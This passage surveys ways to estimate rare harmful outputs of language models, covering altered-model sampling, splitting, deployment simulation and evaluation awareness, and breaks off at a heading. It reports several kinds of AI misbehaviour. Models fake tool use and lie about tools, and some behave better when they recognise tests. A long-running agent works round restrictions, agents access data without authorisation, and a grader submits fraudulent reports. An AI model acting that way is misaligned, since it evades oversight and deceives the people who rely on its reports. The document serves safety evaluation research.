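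When Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately broke the assumption in the password game by testing only with the mildest family of prompts, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two pools of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. A beta test can therefore give a poor forecast even if its users look typical on average.

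If queries at every high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test pool, a developer can allow for this shift by making the forecast for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the worst-query risk for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%. The limit of ten is hard to justify for kinds of query that the developer has not seen.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. They hope that past queries will still represent future ones for many kinds of risk, so that developers can build tests from usage records or a small beta release. They also point out that the main alternative, searching directly for inputs that cause failures, can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

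Their reply about scale is less convincing. Their experiments extended forecasts by at most three powers of ten, yet they write that reaching billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six powers of ten, and another rare kind of query could appear with each additional power.

Their best answer is to keep forecasting after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among live queries, refit the line as new ones arrive, and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Using live queries would also reduce the problem of distribution shift. In the example with the rare language, the first such query would arrive after about 10,000 others, and the model would have an 80% chance of responding harmlessly. If it did, the developer could discover the 20% risk before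 it caused any harm by measuring that query's elicitation probability.

This would require the developer to specify the harmful behaviour in advance and estimate elicitation probabilities for live queries. The warning would also come too late to inform the decision to release the model. If the rare queries had an elicitation probability close to 100%, the first sign of them would almost certainly be a harmful response.

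## Measuring rare harmful outputs by sampling from an altered model

Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when Angell and colleagues took one answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries. These were plain requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, with no attempt to get round the safety training. Four other models showed the same pattern:

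| Model | Queries with a harmful answer when asked once | Queries with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A query can count towards the last column even if almost none of its answers are harmful. One with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. A user who sends such a query once is very unlikely to get a harmful answer, but someone who resends it thousands of times probably will.

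The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per query it had given harmful answers to more queries.

Sampling this heavily took more than three million answers per model, so Angell and colleagues looked for a way to measure each query's elicitation probability with less computation.

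### Sampling from a less safe version

They used importance sampling, as researchers do in crash simulations, but altered the model instead of the traffic. They shifted the model's internal activity so that it refused less often, sampled answers from this altered version, and had a language model judge whether each answer was harmful. Like each simulated crash, each harmful answer carries a weight, which is the probability that the original model gives exactly that answer divided by the probability that the altered version does.

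This is easier than simulating traffic in one respect. Engineers have to estimate from road data how often drivers cut in, but a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a computer can calculate both probabilities directly.

Suppose that the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 samples, and that the alteration makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely. The altered version then answers harmfully one time in five, and each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0005. In 500 samples there will be about 100 harmful answers, so the estimate is

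100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001

With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all.

Real weights vary because small differences in token probability multiply over the length of an answer. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a 5% higher probability than the altered model does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. One harmful answer with that weight among 500 samples would push the estimated probability far above 1. A stronger alteration can therefore make the estimate worse, even though it produces more harmful answers.

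The ideal altered model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model's harmful answers. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so one sample would be enough. But nobody can build this model without already knowing that probability. Angell and colleagues instead tried different strengths of alteration, and different ways of blending the altered model with the original, on a tenth of the queries. They kept the combination that came closest to the ideal and used it for every query.

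The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities near one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. The method also worked on harmless but leading questions, where the faults were inventing facts and agreeing too readily with the user. The reduction in samples was larger for excessive agreement, the rarer fault.

This check doesn't extend to much rarer answers. Ten thousand direct samples give little information about probabilities below one in 10,000, and the comparison left out queries whose samples contained no harmful answer. No direct test confirms the far lower estimates, such as the five-in-a-trillion probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

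Mild rewording changed Phi-4's estimates by orders of magnitude, as it did Llama-3.1-8B's. It raised this estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, and the estimate for the question about spreading xenophobia from about one in a million to 19%. When Angell and colleagues directly sampled answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

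Splitting methods write a small probability as a product of larger ones. If every path to event E passes through A and then B,

P(E) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(E given B)

Each factor may be large enough to measure with a modest sample, even if E itself is very rare.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often prompts cause runaway answers. Their method, RARETRAP, requires only prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. In one test, the event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6:

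| Prompts sampled | Answer length to reach | Share that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random prompts | 878 tokens | 0.1 |
| 1,000 with answers of at least 878 tokens | 1,719 tokens | 0.1 |
| 1,000 with answers of at least 1,719 tokens | 8,118 tokens | 0.1 |
| 1,000 with answers of at least 8,118 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 0.335 |

The first three lengths were not fixed in advance. At each step, the program set the next threshold at the length that the longest tenth of the answers reached. It then made small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those answers, and kept a change only if the new answer still passed the threshold. The estimate is

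0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one prompt in 3,000. The whole test took 3,700 prompts, because each step reused 100 from the step before. Among 3,700 random prompts, only about one would have produced such an answer, which is too few to measure a rate.

Splitting works best when severity rises gradually. If a model's answers jumped from ordinary lengths to endless ones, the search would have no intermediate lengths to guide it. The prompts at each step also descend from the same 100 survivors, so they provide less information than 1,000 independent prompts would.

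Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for very long answers and for answers that were almost entirely repetition. They tested two commercial models for very long answers only. With the same source of prompts, the estimated share of very long answers ranged from 0.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The estimate was 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in nearly all of those cases hidden reasoning used up the whole token limit and the user received no text. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% range. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons cover.

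Splitting can also work on answers the model is still writing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause unfinished answers at intervals and use the model's internal activity to group them by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They then copy answers in the sparse groups and drop some from the crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights to keep each group's total weight the same.

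Suppose that 1,000 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.001, and ten look as if they may turn harmful. The program replaces those ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. It cuts the other 990 to 500. If 50 of the copies turn harmful and none of the other answers does, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.00002, or one in 1,000. Sampling 1,000 answers directly would have produced about one harmful answer instead of 50. However, the 50 harmful answers share at most ten different beginnings.

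This method samples text only from the original model, so it doesn't need an altered version. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups the answers, although poor grouping makes it less precise.

### Scoring an estimate of a rare probability

The usual measures of error work badly for comparing such methods on rare events. Relative squared error, for example, is (p/q − 1)², where q is the true probability and p is the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 81, while an estimate of zero has an error of only 1, so a method that always reported zero would look better than one that overestimated tenfold.

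Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a paper from July 2026, propose a proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting an honest best estimate. The penalty is the integral, from t = q to t = p, of

(t − q)(t + ε)^(−α)

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They multiply the result by q^(α − 2), so that an estimate ten times too high costs about the same whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. With ε small enough to ignore, the penalties are:

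| Estimate | Penalty with α = 1.5 | Penalty with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

The choice of α changed which method scored best. Parulekar and Liu estimated the share of random inputs for which a given token would be a model's top prediction for the next token. They tested eight types of input on three very small models, using tokens with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. With α at 1.5, their own splitting method scored better than the strongest competing method on two models and roughly the same on the third. With α at 2, the competing method scored better because it tended to overestimate and so avoided the heaviest penalties.

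A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has reason to prefer the second setting, since an underestimate may lead them to release a dangerous model. But the true values in this test were uncertain because they came from about four billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many inputs, which gives a typical error of 48%.

### Rarer events and fine-tuned models

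In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues apply the altered-model approach to much rarer events. They estimate the probability that a model's continuation of a fixed prompt contains a given word, a combination of words, or enough profanity to trigger a simple classifier. They train the altered model instead of shifting the original model's internal activity. Each round of training makes the event more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

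They chose words as events because their true probabilities are easy to calculate. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, including those it doesn't write. Adding up these probabilities over ordinary samples gives a precise figure even for a word that never appears in them.

The test covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in continuations of 10 to 50 tokens from two small models. Yang and colleagues count a method as accurate enough if 95% of its estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in the longest continuations from GPT-2 Small, reaching that accuracy took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Even counting the computation used to train the altered version, the method reduced total computation about 950-fold.

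The savings in computation were smaller for more complicated events. For three words that could appear in any order, the best saving was 11-fold. In four of the five such cases, direct sampling took less computation overall because training used more than it saved.

Developers often fine-tune a model, giving it extra training on a narrow task, to make a particular failure rarer. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz use ALE to estimate how often the failure still occurs. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through the time it takes. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, which can leak. Two thousand samples usually contain no failures either before or after the fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether it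 helped.

Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities and continue past the original model until failures become common. They measure the failure rate there, then estimate the fine-tuned model's rate by extending a straight line back to it on a logarithmic scale. One batch of about 1,000 judged samples is enough to estimate both the measured rate and the line's slope, because the token probabilities of each failure show how quickly it becomes rarer as the model is shifted back toward the fine-tuned version.

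In the example, 124 of 1,024 samples failed at a point 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model, where one step is the size of the original fine-tuning. If each step back divided the failure rate by five, the fine-tuned model would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000. If each step divided it by six, the model would fail about 0.6 times in 100,000, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate considerably.

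Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. The evidence comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

In these studies, the rarest events that researchers could check were also the least like real harms:

| Study | Event | Rarest probabilities checked |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer to a given query | About 1 in 10,000 |
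| Reichherzer and colleagues | A specific kind of insecure code | A few in 100,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu | A given token as the model's top choice | 1 in a billion |
| Yang and colleagues | Given words in a short continuation | 1 in a billion |

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 samples, and the automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The measured rate will settle at about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the true rate, however many samples the developer takes. Importance sampling reaches the same wrong figure with fewer samples. Missed harms matter less, since a judge that missed half of all harmful answers would only halve the estimate.

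False alarms could also inflate the count of queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000, but the results for Olmo-3-7B help bound this effect. For 82% of the queries, the judge flagged none of that model's 10,000 answers. If false alarms were equally likely on every query, the judge would wrongly flag at most about two in every 100,000 harmless answers. At that rate, false alarms would explain no more than 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, although the judge might make more mistakes on that model's wording.

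Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that a judge fails to detect. They hope for better judges, but these would cost more per answer, which would make it more useful to need fewer answers. A smaller sample also makes human checking practical. People could read all of the roughly 100 flagged answers in the earlier example, though this would catch only false alarms.

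Liu and colleagues point out that if developers later correct their definition of harm, they can apply the new definition to their existing samples and still get an estimate that is right on average. Samples from an altered model may not allow this, because a model altered to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce another.

Reichherzer and colleagues avoided using language models to judge outputs. They checked short pieces of code with a program and longer ones with executable tests. This is much more reliable, but it works only for failures that a program can detect.

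### Which prompts to count

An elicitation probability describes one query, so a failure rate also depends on the reference distribution, which is the set of prompts the rate covers and how common each one is. For example, if one person in 1,000 asked Phi-4 the xenophobia question in the wording most likely to produce a harmful answer, and everyone else used the original wording, the overall rate of harmful answers would be about 200 times the rate for the original wording.

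Angell and colleagues used small existing sets of queries because they needed prompts that cause misbehaviour often enough to check by direct sampling. They suggest building a model of ordinary users and estimating how often misbehaviour occurs on the prompts it generates.

Eshra and colleagues built their own distribution of prompts with a program that turns 200 random numbers into 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary. These prompts are unlike ordinary requests, and a safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the small model changes the prompts and therefore the estimate. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave very long answers 54.5% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% of the time with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's.

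They reply that their figures are "controlled reference measures" for comparing models on the same prompts, and do not show how common a behaviour is in use. But even the comparisons depend on the prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had a higher rate of extreme repetition than Qwen3.8-27B with two sources of prompts, but the rate was 1.2 times as high with one and seven times as high with the other.

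### Failures that the altered model rarely produces

Reweighting can't supply failures that are missing from the sample, as with the crash simulator without fallen ladders. Angell and colleagues blend the original model into the altered one so that every answer the original could give remains possible, but a single run of 500 or 1,000 samples may still contain none of the failures that matter most.

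Reichherzer and colleagues measured the effect on longer coding tasks, where a model can fail in several ways. They checked what share of the failing programs found by direct sampling were also produced by the altered model. When nearly all of them were, reweighting was usually accurate to within about 50%. In one case where none were, the estimate was 77 times too low. In another, the estimate was 11 times too high because a single rare failure with a large weight dominated the total.

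They rely on the straight line, which doesn't require the altered model to reproduce every kind of failure, and keep the reweighted estimate as a cross-check. In those two cases, the line's estimate was within about 30% of the direct count. But when they repeated the first task with a version from earlier in the fine-tuning, the altered model did reproduce most of the failures. In that case the line's estimate was five times too high, and reweighting worked better. A developer could not tell which case applied without doing the direct count that both methods are meant to replace.

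Yang and colleagues try to prevent the problem during training by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model if the weights of the sampled failures become too uneven. They acknowledge that similar weights are only weak evidence of success, because the neglected failures, which would have large weights, are missing from the sample.

Different methods can also roughly agree and all be wrong. In one of the coding tasks, direct sampling found eight failures in about 100,000 samples. The straight-line estimate was eight times too low, and the estimates from two versions of reweighting were 18 and 24 times too low. Because the three estimates were within a factor of three of one another, a developer who compared them would have seen little sign of a problem.

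## Replaying ordinary conversations to predict misbehaviour after release

Most of the language-model tests described so far used queries chosen to make a model fail, so they can't show how often ordinary users will see a failure. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real messages that people recently sent to an older model. The share of bad answers serves as a forecast of the rate after release. Recent traffic defines normal conditions here, so the forecast holds only if people use the new model much as they used the old one.

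### From old conversations to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five steps. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT to plan a trip, corrected a date and then asked about train fares. A program picks the question about fares at random from recent traffic, keeps the conversation through that question, and deletes the old model's answer and everything after it. The new model then writes its own answer.

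Next, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers have not yet listed. They add any it finds to their list and finalise the instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether an answer shows a given misbehaviour. If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 answers, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

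The same grader produces both the forecast and the later count, so the two can match even if the grader misses much of the misbehaviour. For some categories, the grader also relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. For example, it counts a false statement as a "fabricated fact" only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement isn't true.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Each forecast needs traffic from the previous model, so the four releases allowed three forecasts. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

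The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's usual evaluations of disallowed content use difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Each case pairs a category with a release, so the same category can appear up to three times.

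Three of the six misses on the difficult prompts concerned extremism. In each case, neither the old nor the new model had given an extremist answer to those prompts, so the comparison was a tie, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without the three ties, the score is nine out of ten for the simulation and seven out of ten for the difficult prompts. The ties still show a weakness in the difficult prompts, because extremist answers became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while the rate on those prompts stayed at zero.

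The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much further out:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
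| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

A much simpler forecast is that rates will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It beat the forecast in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where they changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much, so it can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest.

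The average score is also a poor measure of how well the simulation predicts rare misbehaviour. It penalises each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed counts, so common categories dominate. The simulation at least predicted a rise in extremism, but its poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened its score over 70 times as much as the extremism forecast improved it. Rare misbehaviour has almost no influence on the result, even if it is the most harmful kind.

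### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by more than 80%, but it roughly tripled, to 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

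To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the environment in which the simulation generated its answers. This environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so it must have contributed at least a factor of eight to the error on calculator hacking.

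The researchers mainly suspect that the calculator hacking error arose because they generated the answers through different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. They suspect a poor imitation of the browser less, even though calculator hacking involves a tool.

A developer can run a similar check before release by simulating the old model on its own traffic. If the simulated rates don't match the real ones, the simulator has a fault. The check would miss a fault that matters only for the new model, such as an error in a tool that the old model rarely used.

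Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of simulated answers would have revealed it before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common behaviour.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying conversations is harder for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. An unreleased model can't safely use the real tools, because it could leak data or damage systems during the test. Another language model therefore has to simulate what each tool would have returned.

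Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the tool simulator access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A second model then compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all four.

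The original conversation helps most when the new model acts much like the old one. If both run the same command, the simulator can return the recorded result. If the new model acts very differently, it will run commands that have no recorded result, and the simulator will have to predict one.

### How rare a failure can the simulation find?

OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a billion real messages, a failure at that rate would occur about 5,000 times.

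Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more occurrences than measuring a known one, because the audit has to notice a pattern. For its audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic, the team assumed that it would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 answers. It also allowed for up to ten new types, and wanted at most a 5% chance that any sufficiently common one would appear too seldom. Each type could then have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which requires an expected count of about 20. This gives a threshold of

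20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000

or about one in 35,000. By the same rule, an audit of 200,000 simulated answers before release would be reliable only for misbehaviour at least as common as one in 10,000. The assumption about ten occurrences is also optimistic for subtle misbehaviour, which a model could show many times without the audit flagging it.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest a form of importance sampling to find such failures, and recommend other tests for the rarest risks. OpenAI describes replaying conversations as a complement to adversarial testing.

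The forecasts also draw on a limited set of conversations. The main study covered only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, OpenAI employees, and everything sent through Codex or the API, such as requests from a company's agent that processes invoices overnight.

### Evaluation awareness

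Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in use. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of staged tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a hundredth of the true figure.

Williams and colleagues used several methods to measure GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They gave whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the original model's chain of thought for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

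| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming means covertly working against the developer's aims, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The monitor's ratings also indicated that metagaming often affected what the model did in both groups of tests. Its average influence was 51 out of 100 in scheming tests and 73 in reward-hacking tests, compared with less than 0.1 in real traffic.

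The first column measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about being tested while it worked. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork. The other two columns would miss any awareness that the model didn't write down in its reasoning.

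A model's awareness that it is being tested is a particular problem when testing rare events. A sample of ordinary chats is unlikely to include an agent finding someone else's password, so a developer who wants to know what the agent would do needs an invented situation. The more unusual the situation, the more it may look like a test. Replaying ordinary conversations avoids this problem but leaves out most of the unusual situations.

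GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by very different amounts in different tests. In one staged test, modelled on an earlier security incident, the misbehaviour rate fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that the improvement was only two- to threefold in more realistic work settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a deployment simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

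The difference could mean that Astra recognised the staged test, or that OpenAI's training had worked best on situations like the earlier incident. In both cases, the twofold improvement is a better guide to Astra's behaviour in ordinary coding work than the drop to zero. Transformer reported that Apollo, an outside group that tested Astra, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested was high enough that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

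Astra was also less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. This weakens deployment simulation too, because a grader that relies on the model's reasoning will count fewer cases if the model stops writing down its intentions. The forecast and the rate measured after release would both be too low, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

### A model that kept trying

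OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. They came from an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it.

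The failures were hard to detect by looking at one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something its user would never have approved. A safeguard that checks each step separately may allow the whole sequence.

OpenAI was monitoring the model and had limited access to it, so the company was able to pause the deployment. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards over the next several weeks.

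Replaying the failures tests whether the safeguards work on problems already seen. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing and publishing the details, but doubts that the changes address the underlying tendency to ignore restrictions that block a task. If that tendency remains, the model may act on it in situations unlike any of those recorded, much as Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after an update meant to prevent it.

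Replaying short chats from past traffic would almost certainly not have revealed these failures before release, because they developed over long tasks. Replaying coding tasks might have revealed some of them, since the new model could have continued where the old one had stopped. But the old records end where the old model stopped, so the tool simulator would have had to invent how real security controls respond to actions that no earlier model had tried. If the simulated controls had always held, the new model would have looked safer than it was.

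### The incidents OpenAI disclosed

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports on misbehaving agents under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch. The total had reached 19 by 16 October, according to a later article, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Broadly, the agents did things nobody had authorised, such as accessing data or systems without permission.

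The reports don't give a failure rate, because calculating one would also require the number of tasks that agents completed without incident. The rate may well have been tiny. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, from July 2026, says that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, "though absolute rates remain low". One of the incidents involved a model from this family.

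Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI typically did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four it disclosed in mid-October all happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. The last step of deployment simulation is to compare the forecast with what happened after release, and a comparison made in July would have missed those three incidents.

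Some incidents occurred during training or testing, which a forecast of behaviour after release doesn't cover. An agent with internet access can do harm during this period, before anyone has decided whether to release it. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning.

The automated graders were not always reliable. In one case, a grader did not consistently mark an agent's unauthorised access as a problem. In the most recent case, from 6 October, the grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that fails to detect cheating will reward it, which makes it more likely to recur. A grader that misses a type of failure can therefore make it more common during training and then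 cause the forecast to miss it too.

### What past traffic can say about a new kind of use

Suppose that a share s of the messages after release belongs to a new kind of use, and that the model misbehaves at a rate r₁ in familiar use and r₂ in the new use. The overall rate is

(1 − s) × r₁ + s × r₂

The simulation estimates r₁ but not s or r₂, however many old conversations it replays. If r₁ is 5 in 100,000, and 1% of messages belong to a new use in which the model misbehaves one time in 100, the overall rate is about 15 in 100,000. The forecast would be too low by a factor of three, and two-thirds of the misbehaviour would come from the new use, which was absent from the sample.

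Some changes in traffic are less serious. At exam time, more students ask for help with essays, but earlier samples already contain such requests, so a developer could give them more weight. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card warns that traffic drifts, so its simulated rates reflect a particular point in time. In the GPT-5 series, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Using the most recent conversations should reduce errors from this drift.

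Old chats can remain useful for years. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. This suggests that people's ordinary chatbot conversations change slowly enough for outside researchers to make rough forecasts from public data. But the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in a given category only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

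Replaying past conversations is less reliable when a model gains a new tool or becomes much more persistent, because people may start giving it tasks they would never have given the old one. The researchers say their results should not count as evidence of "robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do. The long-running model was such a change. People had no reason to leave earlier models alone for days, so past traffic could hardly show what would happen when they did.

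A developer has to collect new traffic for a new use. In July, OpenAI did this by starting with limited, monitored access, since "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Early conversations can then be starting points for the next simulation. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes looking for new failures in users' responses, by having a reasoning model read real conversations and work out what went wrong. Users' responses are a useful signal when they complain that an answer is false, but not when they never discover what an agent did overnight.

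A limited-access trial can miss a rare kind of use if it is too small or not varied enough, just as a small test can miss a rare kind of query. OpenAI's employees may use a model differently from the company's customers, so an internal trial can miss a new kind of use altogether. A trial also involves real actions, unlike a simulation, so a serious failure may cause harm before anyone notices it.

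## Estimating and detecting failures that have never been observed

Most of the tests described so far work only if the failure, or something close to it, appears in at least one sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a US non-profit, wants to use a model's internal structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that appears in no sample. Engineers do something similar when they use a fault tree to estimate the frequency of a reactor accident that has never happened. ARC also hopes to recognise a new kind of failure the first time it occurs, because the computation behind it would differ from the one behind the model's normal outputs. So far, ARC's estimates beat sampling on networks with random weights, but not on the trained models that people use.

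### The catastrophe detector

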